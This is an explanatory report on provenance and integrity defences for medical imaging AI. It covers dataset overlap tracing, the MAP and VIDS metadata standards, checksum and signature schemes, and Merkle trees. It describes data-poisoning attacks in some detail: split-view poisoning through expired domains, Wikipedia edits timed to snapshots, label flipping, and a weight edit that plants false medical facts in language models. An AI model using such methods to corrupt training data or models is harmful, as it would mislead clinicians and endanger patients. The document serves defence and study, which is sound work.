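- The Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD) went into AbdomenCT-1K, which went into a larger collection called CADS.
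- AutoPET, a set of whole-body PET/CT scans, went into both FLARE23 and DAP Atlas.

Neither FLARE23 nor DAP Atlas contains the other, so a developer who trains on the first and tests on the second may mistakenly believe that they are independent. Removing CT-ORG from AbdomenAtlas 1.1 might not remove the liver scans, because they arrived by two routes. LiTS and the liver portion of MSD also overlap, despite their different names.

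The hash results suggest that such connections are common. The team counted 782 datasets from OpenNeuro, a repository of brain scans, as one, which left 253 datasets in total. Of these, 136 shared at least one scan with another. The largest connected group had 107 datasets, including LiTS, AbdomenCT-1K and AbdomenAtlas. A chain of overlaps links any two datasets in the group, even if they have no scan in common.

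A matching hash in this map of overlaps is evidence that two datasets hold the same scan, but it doesn't show which dataset is the source, or whether the scan in both came from a third. That information has to come from papers, release dates or the people involved.

### Following a poisoned source

The graph would also help after an attack, although this is an inference, because the DKFZ study did not look for poisoning and reported none. If someone discovered that an attacker had tampered with scans in LiTS before its release, an investigator would list every dataset that LiTS's outgoing arrows lead to, then repeat the process from each of those until no new names appeared. With the routes above, the list would contain AbdomenCT-1K, CT-ORG, AbdomenAtlas 1.1 and CADS, followed by every model trained on any of them.

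Collections on that list may not contain the scans in question, since a collection may have taken only part of its source. Perceptual hashes could narrow the list by showing which collections contain those scans. They could also extend it, because a match would identify the liver portion of MSD even if no document mentioned the overlap. The DKFZ website lets anyone compare hashes with about 526,000 from public datasets. Users compute their hashes on their own computers, so no patient images leave the hospital. Recalling the whole connected group would be a mistake, as many of its 107 members probably contain no scan from LiTS.

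A small bright mark would flip few of the hash's bits or none, because in a CT scan of 512×512×200 voxels, each of the 4,096 values represents a block of roughly 32×32×12 voxels. The marked copy would still match its clean original, so the hash would not reveal the tampering. If the match led an investigator to a clean copy, they could subtract one scan from the other to see the mark, but the match alone would not identify the altered copy.

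The hash covers only the image, so a match does not show whether false labels were copied too. If AbdomenAtlas had replaced the labels it received with new ones, it would have inherited the scans without the false labels. A complete graph would need to track images and labels separately.

Shared sources could also defeat the usual safeguard of testing a model on outside data. In the brain-tumour audit, 82.9% of SARTAJ's 3,264 images were also in Nickparvar's collection, leaving only 559 new ones. Anyone who trained a model on Nickparvar's images and used SARTAJ for "external validation" was therefore mostly testing it on its training images. If the shared images had false labels, the model would be marked correct for repeating them, and its scores might not arouse suspicion. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 duplicates from Nickparvar's test set, the average accuracy of nine kinds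 of model changed by less than one percentage point.

### MAP, a record for collections

Because a search after the fact misses so much, Kirchhoff and colleagues want curators to record the sources when they build a collection. They propose a short machine-readable form called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance).

| Part of the form | What the curator enters |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Dataset or collection; title, identifier, version, licence; number of items and what counts as an item; type of scan; body region |
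| Source datasets, one entry for each | Name and identifier; extent of reuse (full, subset, partial, unknown); relationship (subset, version, derivation, aggregation, unknown); notes |
| Duplicate handling | Whether the curator removed duplicates; level of the check (patient, study, series or image); method and reference |
| Overlap assessment | Datasets compared; level; result (none, suspected, confirmed, unknown); method |
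| Processing steps | Name, type and description of each step; software; date; purpose; input and output datasets |
| Contributors | People, organisations or software; identifiers; affiliations; roles |
| Additional notes | Anything else, including doubts |

The source entries supply the arrows of the graph. If two collections both list AutoPET, a program can warn a developer before they are merged. The processing steps explain why a file no longer matches its old checksum. If they show that the curator cropped the scans, the reader also knows not to rely on the standard hash threshold.

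The form leaves out some details that would help trace an attack. It has no checksum field, so anyone can attach the same version label to different files. It describes whole datasets, not individual scans, although its designers say that curators could add scan identifiers where these survive. It also has no dedicated field for whether a collection kept its source's labels, though a careful curator could record that in the notes or as an annotation step.

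### VIDS, a record for annotations

MAP records which dataset a scan came from, but an investigator may also need to know who labelled it. In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026), who work at the company Princeton Medical Systems, propose a standard for recording this, the Verified Imaging Dataset Standard. It gives every annotation, such as an outline of a lung nodule, a small companion file.

| Part of the file | Fields |
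|---|---|
| Identification | Version of the standard; type of annotation; name of the scan file; meaning of each label number |
| Annotator | Identifier or name; credentials; specialty; institution |
| Process | Software and version; date; minutes spent; manual, semi-automated or automated |
| Quality control | Reviewer; date; outcome (approved, revisions, rejected); confidence score |

A free program checks a dataset against 21 rules, or 15 for prototypes. The 21 rules cover the folder layout, companion files, statistics on annotator agreement, and the split into training and test data.

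Each annotation needs only an annotator's identifier and either a date or the name of the software, so "radiologist_001" and "3D Slicer" would pass. Muthu and Shalen deliberately set this low minimum so that thin records would at least be visible. Their demonstration dataset, 100 chest CT scans from the public LIDC-IDRI set, passes all 21 rules even though its companion files list only a "Radiologist Panel" and a date range of 2004 to 2010. The original project had kept its readers anonymous. By the paper's scale, agreement between the readers was poor for 27 of the 89 patients with annotations.

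The pair also scored four well-known public datasets on 22 points that correspond to VIDS requirements, giving half marks for information that exists but is not machine-readable.

| Dataset | Provenance, of 5 | Total, of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI (chest CT) | 1.0 | 6.0 (27%) |
| BraTS (brain MRI) | 0.5 | 8.5 (39%) |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0 | 4.5 (20%) |
| MSD (several kinds of scan) | 0 | 6.5 (30%) |

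The average provenance score is 0.375 out of 5, which Muthu and Shalen round up to 0.4 and report as 8%. They scored other people's datasets against their own standard, VIDS. A VIDS dataset gets 22 out of 22 by construction, while the older datasets lost points for lacking features, such as a marker file, that their creators had never been asked to include. The zeros are still informative because they mean that a user cannot look up who or what produced a given label. In CheXpert, a program produced the labels by reading radiologists' reports, so the useful entry would be the version of that program.

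Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) had no such standard to promote in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*. Thirty observers reviewed the documentation of 458 tasks from medical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2023. They found that the annotators' level of expertise was unclear or missing in 27% of tasks, and that only 59% had sufficiently detailed licence information. These results are poor, but much better than the 8% in the VIDS audit. Part of the gap reflects different criteria, since Reinke and colleagues accepted a description on a website or in a paper, while VIDS gives full marks only for machine-readable records. Many organisers evidently know roughly who annotated their data and describe this in prose. Such descriptions are enough to judge a dataset in general, but not to identify which scans a dishonest contractor labelled.

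### False entries

The VIDS program checks only that someone has filled in the required fields. A contractor who sold false labels could enter a real radiologist's name, 18 minutes of work and an approval by a senior colleague, and pass all 21 rules. A dishonest curator could leave a source out of a MAP form or enter "none" under overlap, and a signature on the form would show only who made the false statement.

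If a curator hides that scans came from a public dataset, outsiders may well discover it with a perceptual-hash search, unless the curator cropped the scans. A false claim that scans came from a respected source is harder to refute, because a search that finds no matches could have missed them. Outsiders can't detect a false annotator's name from the images. They would have to ask the named radiologist, because having another radiologist reread the scans would test only the labels.

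The hospital that made the scans is in the best position to check, because it has the originals in its archive, but it must be able to match a published scan to its own records. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend preserving original identifiers wherever possible, including when a team converts scans to another format. Privacy rules often prevent that for public releases. The de-identification mapping file may then be the only link between a suspicious scan and the patient's actual diagnosis, which is a practical reason to keep it safe.

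## Web-hosted training images and the check against recorded checksums

Many of the largest datasets for general image models contain only web addresses and captions, whereas the datasets that the DKFZ team compared contain the scans themselves. Every user of a web-address list has to download the pictures from the websites that host them. LAION-5B lists about five billion addresses, and the images fill several hundred terabytes. Curators publish lists because storage is expensive and because copyright or privacy rules may prevent them from distributing the pictures. A hospital that adapts a foundation model may depend on such a list without seeing it.

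Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can exploit the delay between when a curator visits a website and when a user does. Their defence is to publish a checksum for every image, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. *The PS-Battles Dataset* (2018), a list of original and manipulated pictures, already had a checksum for each image to catch faulty downloads, and *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) had proposed cryptographic hashing against poisoning. Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed the web-hosted datasets were and persuaded several maintainers to publish hashes.

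### Buying part of a dataset

The holder of a domain name pays a recurring fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. Suppose a dataset curator's software visits a hobbyist's website in 2021 and records the address of a photograph captioned "apple". The hobbyist lets the domain lapse, and in 2022 an attacker buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture with the original caption.

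Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. The attacker also doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, as long as they keep the domain.

To measure the risk, the team looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then calculated what share of the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains that offered the most images per dollar. The table shows six of the datasets.

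| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
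| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 million | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

Control of 0.01% of a dataset cost no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 images.

The download counts come from domains the team bought, six for each dataset. They logged requests for a year and counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for images from the dataset, which excluded search engines and other crawlers. More than 800 downloads met these conditions. An attacker could have poisoned all of them, but the team's server returned only "not found" errors. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several machines.

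### What 1,000 images can do

The team tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, which they used to train CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. For each of ten categories, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains for sale. They replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture to try to make the trained model label that picture with the category's name. The attack worked for six of the ten categories. They also tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures, and succeeded with nine.

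A thousand images are 0.00025% of the 408 million in the dataset. (The paper's appendix prints 0.000025%, which must be an error.) But to save computing costs, the team planted all 20 attacks in the same training run, so the model learned from up to 20,000 altered images, or 0.005% of the dataset. Ten targets for each goal is also a small sample.

These attacks changed the model's answer for particular pictures chosen in advance, and the test included no clinical task. An attacker who wanted a model to misread future patients' X-rays would need a trigger that worked on new images. The test shows that an attacker who controls only the images, and not the captions, can corrupt a large model, but it didn't measure the success rate of a medical backdoor.

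### The search for real attacks

After an attack of this kind, the images at an address should differ from those at the dataset's release, and the domain should have a new owner. Carlini and colleagues looked for both signs. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they found one domain with both when they compared images by similarity. Its new owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing cryptographic hashes flagged two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily, and the same owners had re-encoded the images.

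The team found no domain in LAION-400M with both traces. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none appeared malicious. The search covered only two datasets and ended in 2022, so it is reasonable evidence only that nobody was doing this on a large scale at the time.

### Poisoning timed to a snapshot

Datasets built from scheduled copies of a website have a related weakness. English Wikipedia releases a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and the software that makes it copies the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when the software will reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and insert a false statement just beforehand. Volunteers may remove the statement soon afterwards, but it stays in the snapshot.

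Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They made no edits themselves. A checksum would not help, because the snapshot is the first copy and its hash would be computed from text that already contains the false statement. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Moderators would catch about 90% of the malicious edits with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

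### The acceptance rule

Let *x* be the image file that the curator downloaded, and *H* a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. The curator publishes *h* = *H*(*x*) with the image's address and caption. A later user downloads a file *x′* from the same address and accepts it only if *H*(*x′*) = *h*.

If the hashes match, the downloaded file *x′* is in practice identical to the one the curator hashed. Someone who buys the domain later can't substitute another image, but can still remove the original by serving nothing or a file that fails the check. Discarding files that fail keeps altered images out of the dataset but doesn't guarantee that the dataset is complete. The user's software also has to check the raw file before resizing it.

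The rule assumes that the curator's first copy was sound, which isn't certain even for a new dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total. If an attacker had bought a domain before the curator's software reached it, the published hash would match the poisoned image. The same would happen if a curator added hashes to an old dataset by downloading everything again after an attacker had bought a domain. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues supplied backup hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it.

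The list of hashes, like any manifest, also has to be authentic, and a dishonest curator could give different users different lists. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of all addresses, captions and hashes, like the logs that record website security certificates, so that everyone can check whether they received the same list. The captions also need protection because *H*(*x*) covers only the image. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images.

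*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs in which the text on the screen differs from the text that software extracts. A human reviewer and a language model would read different text in such a file, even though its hash would match for every user.

The security conference reviewers who accepted the 2023 paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They added that curators might leave the checks out because they discard a great many good images.

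### What the check costs

The team compared the original LAION-400M with their own later downloads and counted 175 million modified images in April 2022 and 183 million in August. If the curators had recorded hashes for the original files, and all 183 million had failed the check, a user in August 2022 would have kept at most:

408 million − 183 million = 225 million images, or 55%

This is a rough estimate, because the team had no original files to hash. They counted an image as modified if the similarity between its CLIP embedding (the list of numbers the model uses to represent a picture) and the original embedding was below 0.99. Many re-encoded images would stay above that threshold but have a different hash, so the real loss could be larger, and dead links would add to it. But 175 million images had apparently changed in the first five months and only 8 million more in the next four.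 Websites probably don't change so unevenly, so some of the difference may come from how the images were resized before embedding, in which case the loss would be smaller.

An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled about 204,000 images in LAION-400M. By this estimate, a user who checked images against their recorded checksums would have discarded roughly 900 for each one that the attacker could have poisoned.

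The figure for CC3M is firmer because the team had the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so the check would have discarded 62% of the images still available. According to Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of LAION-400M later added hashes but made them optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

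A perceptual hash would save most of the images that websites have only resized or re-encoded, and COYO-700M includes one. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches that of the original. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of how technology companies report child abuse images, notes that efficient attacks of this kind exist for PhotoDNA and PDQ, two perceptual hashes used to help identify such images. An attacker who adds only a small trigger to the original, such as a small mark on a CT scan, may not need to make this adjustment. Perceptual hashes are useful for removing advertisements and unrelated pictures but offer weak protection against a deliberate attack.

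One compromise would be to discard an image that fails its checksum only if its domain has also changed hands since the original crawl. This idea draws on Carlini and colleagues' search for real attacks, although they did not test it as a defence. It would keep many images with harmless edits, but it would miss images replaced by an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

### Hashes that nobody checked

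PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their work, but neither had an official download program, so users relied on scripts written by others. The team examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program. Users who didn't verify the hashes could download a replaced image without warning, even though the correct hash was in the list.

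After the team contacted the maintainers, CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added a verification option to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023) included them in CommonPool, its list of 12.8 billion images and captions, where the SHA-256 field is described as a "safeguard for data poisoning".

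According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, version 1.47.0 computes a SHA-256 hash for every download but still doesn't compare it with a published hash unless the user asks it to. Without that comparison, the program would record a poisoned image's hash as if it were the right one. The page recommends the check to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warns that it will drop some good images.

The example command on that page uses MD5. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and says it may be easy to pad a poisoned file until it matches the original's MD5 hash. That claim overstates MD5's known weakness, which lets an attacker create two files with the same hash. The buyer of an expired domain would need to match the hash of a file someone else made, which the weakness does not allow. SHA-256 is still the better choice, because a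 website's original owner could have prepared a matching pair.

In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) wrote new captions for about 490 million images from existing collections, including about 325.5 million from DataComp. The release includes hashes of the captions, but these cannot detect changes to the images.

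*Theia* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs, from its list of web addresses. The system rejects incomplete downloads and error pages served as images, and it replaces each dead link with another from the list. These are sensible checks for accidental faults, but a complete, valid photograph from a domain's new owner would pass them.

Where licences allow the images to be stored and shared, hosting the files avoids the problem of changing websites. *S1-MMAlign* (2026), a dataset of figures from scientific papers, including biology preprints from bioRxiv, provides its images in archives with SHA-256 checksums. Some systems use the hash as the file's address, so any change to the data produces a new address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs of dog droppings, is available in this form.

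### How medical repositories distribute files

The major medical repositories host their own files, so an attacker can't poison their datasets by buying a domain. MIMIC-CXR, for example, contains 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*). PhysioNet distributes them in numbered versions to users who have completed training and signed an agreement. An attacker would have to tamper with the files before the hospital released them, break into the repository or interfere with a download.

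Checksums can reveal changes made after release if somebody compares them, and the four repositories described here differ in who does so. PhysioNet provides a SHA-256 list for its *MIMIC-III Waveform Database*, and The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA) stores MD5 hashes of its scans. The Genomic Data Commons (GDC), a US repository of cancer genetics, describes its system on its *MD5 Checksum* page, and ImmPort has a checksum system for immunology studies.

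| Repository | Recorded checksums | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet | SHA-256 list for a dataset version | The user, with a separate command |
| TCIA, older download program | MD5 | The program, if the user switches this on |
| GDC | MD5 for every file | The program, automatically |
| ImmPort | A checksum file for each study | The user, by looking up each file |

If TCIA users leave the option off, the older program compares only file sizes. This catches most interrupted downloads, but someone could alter part of a lung in an uncompressed scan without changing the file size. Some outside developers turn on MD5 verification by default. The lion-padis-project's *LIDC-IDRI README*, for instance, describes a script that does this when downloading a well-known set of lung scans through TCIA's program.

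In March 2026 TCIA was replacing its system and planned to publish its open scans with the Imaging Data Commons, which keeps its files in public cloud storage. The TCIA guide describes no checksum setting for the new download program, which was still in public testing. The program uses a list of records to download, which TCIA calls a manifest, but this list may not contain hashes.

A checksum list can also be impractically large or nearly empty. The one for the MIMIC-III waveforms is 639 megabytes. PhysioNet's *Will Two Do?*, the page for a 2021 competition on heart tracings, has a 77-byte list for version 1.0.0 that covers only the licence file. A user's check could therefore pass without verifying any heart tracings.

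PhysioNet's checksum lists are on the same website as the data, so an intruder with enough access could change both. *Establishment of a Chinese critical care database from electronic healthcare records* gives its MD5 hashes in the journal article, where someone who broke into the data server could not alter them. GDC says its checksums are mainly for detecting faulty transfers, disk errors and non-malicious changes.

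Hospitals could record hashes before a dataset reaches any repository. The medical imaging standard DICOM (2026) allows an archive's inventory to include a hash for each stored file, which other software can recompute when it reads the file. If the archive computed this hash on the day of the scan, the hospital could later detect changes made before the data team froze its dataset. After de-identification, the hospital would need to record a new hash and show who had approved it.

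## Signing each step from dataset to deployed model

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file, which a checksum alone cannot show. Clinical AI projects rewrite their files many times between the scanner and the finished model, so a single signature at either end leaves the steps in between unprotected. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) proposes signing the output of every step. The scheme is for software that recognises vehicles by sound, but a hospital could use most of it for X-rays.

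### Forty-eight false labels

Dahme trained a small neural network on about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Its input was a spectrogram of each recording, an image showing the strength of each pitch over time. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme then relabelled 48 trucks as cars, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and the retrained model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

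The 48 labels are a small share of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training set, which is probably why so few were enough. Dahme explains the steady accuracy by noting that an attack that harms only one class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the test data. If 1% of the X-rays in a test set show a collapsed lung, a model that misses all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

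Misclassifying 95.7% of the trucks could have lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points, yet accuracy didn't fall at all, so the bound doesn't fully explain the result. The clean model may already have been poor at recognising trucks, perhaps mistaking them for buses, but Dahme doesn't report how many it got right. Either way, measuring accuracy separately for each class would have exposed the poisoned model, provided the test labels were correct. Overall accuracy reveals less, since a model that labelled every recording a car would score 84.4%.

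In a second experiment, Dahme also added a bright square to the 48 spectrograms as a trigger. The model misclassified 94.9% of the trucks with or without the square, so the trigger had no effect. The experiment therefore provides evidence about false labels but little about working backdoors.

### From sound recordings to X-rays

Dahme lists six unsigned steps and rates how exposed each is to the two attacks, based on judgement rather than measurement. The second column gives each step's nearest equivalent in a pneumonia project.

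| Step in the sound project | Equivalent for X-rays | Risk of false labels | Risk of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Exported X-rays | Low | High |
| Label table | Table of diagnoses | High | Low |
| List of processed files | Dataset manifest | High | High |
| Conversion to spectrograms | Resizing and brightness adjustment | Low | High |
| Split into training and test data | The same split, by patient | High | Medium |
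| Model file | Model file | Not applicable | High |

If the hospital group retrained its pneumonia model, the picture archive would sign each batch of X-rays it exported. The de-identification software would verify that signature, process the images and sign the results. The labelling contractor would sign the table of diagnoses, and the data team would sign the combined dataset version. The training server would start only if all these signatures were valid, and would then sign the model. The hospital's server would verify the model's signature before loading it. If anyone altered a file between two steps, the next step would fail.

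The signed hashes have to cover the labels as well as the spectrogram files. Dahme's table of defences lists hashing the spectrogram files as a way to detect false labels, but the label attack left those files, and therefore their hashes, unchanged.

### A Merkle tree with eight X-rays

Dahme's scheme summarises the dataset in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into a single value called the root. The team first computes a "leaf" for every item:

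leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of original file ‖ hash of processed file)

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the fields end to end. Because the label is one of the fields, changing "pneumonia" to "normal" changes the leaf. (The fields need fixed lengths or separators. Otherwise, identifier 12 with label 3 would produce the same text as identifier 1 with label 23.)

For eight X-rays with leaves L1 to L8, the program builds the tree in three rounds:

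1. It hashes neighbouring leaves together. L1 and L2 give P12, and the other pairs give P34, P56 and P78.
2. It hashes those results in pairs, which gives P1234 and P5678.
3. It hashes P1234 and P5678 together to get the root.

Changing the label on X-ray 3 would change L3, P34, P1234 and the root, so signing the root commits the team to all eight images and their labels.

Suppose an auditor has X-ray 3, its record and the signed root, and wants to confirm that the image was in the dataset. The auditor computes L3 and needs only three other hashes from the team: L4, P12 and P5678. Hashing L3 with L4 gives P34, hashing P12 with P34 gives P1234, and hashing P1234 with P5678 gives a root. If this root matches the signed one, X-ray 3 was in the dataset with the label in its record.

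Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof. A dataset of eight items needs three hashes, because 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>. A dataset of a million items needs 20, because a million is just under 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576). Those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all million hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree's short proofs help outsiders who want to check that one scan is in the dataset. The training server has to hash every file anyway, so a signed manifest would work just as well there. An ordinary Merkle tree also provides no short proof that a scan is absent, so investigators still need the full list to trace a bad batch.

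Dahme's program aborts when the labels no longer match the recorded root, but it builds the tree only after processing the recordings. Any protection before that point has to come from the signatures on the earlier steps.

### What a signature adds to a checksum

A signer has two linked keys, a secret private key and a public key to share. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature from the root, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. An intruder who alters an X-ray can recompute every hash up to the root but can't sign the new root without the private key.

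The verifier has to get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, or the intruder could replace the key too. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page, for example, lists the certificate fingerprints users should see when they verify a Granite language model.

Dahme recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers, because an attacker could save today's signed records and forge new ones once such computers exist. NSA guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures. Publishing each root in an append-only log would also prevent a forger from later inserting an entry under an old date.

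### What a lineage entry should bind

A signature on a model file identifies who approved the file but not how they made it. A lineage entry fills that gap if one signature covers the inputs, the process and the output together. An entry for the retrained pneumonia model could look like this:

| Field | Example | Risk if the entry omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Root of dataset version 7; hash of the starting model | Someone substitutes another dataset or a doctored starting model |
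| Code version | Hash of the training program | The program adds a trigger as it loads the images |
| Settings | Image size, number of passes, random seed, software libraries | Nobody can repeat the run closely |
| Output | Hash of the model file | Someone attaches the entry to a different model |
| Signer and time | The training server and the responsible engineer | Nobody can tell who approved the run |

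The NSA recommends that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision. Each staff member therefore needs their own key, because a shared departmental key would not identify who made a change.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized language models, which are compressed copies with less precise weights that often come from a third party. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. However, in a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files exactly after they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the detailed compression recipe.

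When a hospital compresses an approved model to run on a smaller computer, the original signature doesn't cover the new file. The compression step needs its own entry, with the approved model as an input. If the entry is complete, an auditor can repeat the compression and compare hashes. Training is harder to audit this way, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run and produce slightly different weights. The auditor usually has to trust the signer's account of the training run.

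### Signing tools in use

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim identifies the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim describes something else about it, such as a test score. Developers can already make all three, but the most widely adopted tools focus on integrity.

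| Tool | What it provides | Place in a scheme like Dahme's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | One signature over the hashes of all a model's files | Signs the finished model, and can include datasets |
| Sigstore | Short-lived signing certificates and a public log | Reduces reliance on long-lived private keys |
| in-toto | A format for signed statements about files and steps | Could hold each lineage entry |
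| SLSA | A framework for recording how a build produced a file | Could describe the training run |
| Machine-learning bill of materials | An inventory of models, datasets and software | Helps find affected systems |

Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS library in April 2025, with the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as partners. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature is stored in a separate file, so developers can sign any model format without altering it. The hashes inside that file form an in-toto statement. When the specification appeared in June 2025, fields for details such as training data sources were still planned, so a basic OMS signature doesn't link a model to its data.

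According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It signs them just before publication. CoSAI advises developers to sign at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter the model between then and publication. IBM signed every Granite 4.0 model file it released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its instructions now cover version 5.0 and later, but still describe model signing as experimental.

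These examples show that large publishers have adopted signing, but not that hospitals verify the signatures. The unused hashes for PubFig and FaceScrub are a reason to doubt that they do. There is less evidence that signed datasets have been adopted, although *Sentry* (2025), a research system, treats both datasets and models as files that users should authenticate.

Governments have also begun to agree on what an inventory should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials, which include the model's hash, its lineage, a section on datasets and the signature of whoever compiled the inventory. A hospital can use an inventory to identify a model it uses, but it still has to verify that the installed file matches the listed hash.

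### Tampering with the weights

An attacker can also edit the finished model without touching the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into open language models by changing about 1.1% of the weights, all in one layer.

The layer works a little like a lookup table. It multiplies a vector *k*, which represents a subject such as insulin, by a weight matrix *W*. The result, *Wk*, contains associations that the model uses to continue the sentence. The attacker first finds a vector *v* that would make the model produce the false statement, for instance that insulin treats low blood sugar, and then replaces *W* with:

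*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*, because the two *u*ᵀ*k* terms cancel. The attacker chooses *u* based on how that layer usually represents subjects, so that *u*ᵀ multiplied by an unrelated subject's vector is close to zero. This leaves the model's other knowledge mostly intact.

Han and colleagues tested the attack with 1,025 false biomedical statements. The false completions became much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompts. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, didn't change. The attack was less reliable in a test based on US medical licensing questions, where the edited model's answers differed from the original's in 36.0% of cases. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

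Every checksum on the training data would still match after such an edit, since the attacker never touched the data. A signature on the approved weights would fail verification because the edit changes the model file's hash. But a hospital that verifies a model only at download would miss an edit made on its own server a month later. CoSAI recommends verifying again immediately before loading the model into memory.

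Han and colleagues suggest comparing the hash of a model's weights with the official hash and keeping an unchangeable history of updates, but they haven't tested either measure at scale. Neither would help if someone had edited the weights before the official hash was created. False facts can also survive when another developer adapts the model, so a hospital that fine-tunes a tampered model and signs the result may be signing the false facts too.

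### Recovering from a bad batch

Suppose the hospital group discovers that a contractor's March batch contains 2,400 false labels. By then it has trained three versions of its pneumonia model. The manifests show which datasets contain the batch, and the lineage entries show which models used them.

| Model | Recorded inputs | Affected by the March batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Dataset A, from January | No |
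| Version 2 | Dataset B, which includes the March batch | Yes |
| Version 3 | Version 2 as the starting model, plus new X-rays from June | Yes, through version 2 |

Version 3 is easy to overlook because the June X-rays are sound. It is on the list only because its entry records the starting model's hash.

The hospital takes version 3 out of use, verifies version 1's signature, tests version 1 on recent X-rays, and then restores it. This works only if the hospital has kept the old model file and the software that runs it. Version 1 may perform worse on images from newer machines, in which case it might be safer for radiologists to work without the model for a while.

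The data team then builds a new dataset without the March batch, or with corrected labels, and retrains from version 1 or another unaffected starting model. Fine-tuning version 3 on clean data would be quicker but may not remove a backdoor. The team also has to remove the false labels from the test set, or the new model's correct answers would be scored as errors. The deployment records show when versions 2 and 3 were in use, so doctors know which patients' X-rays to review.

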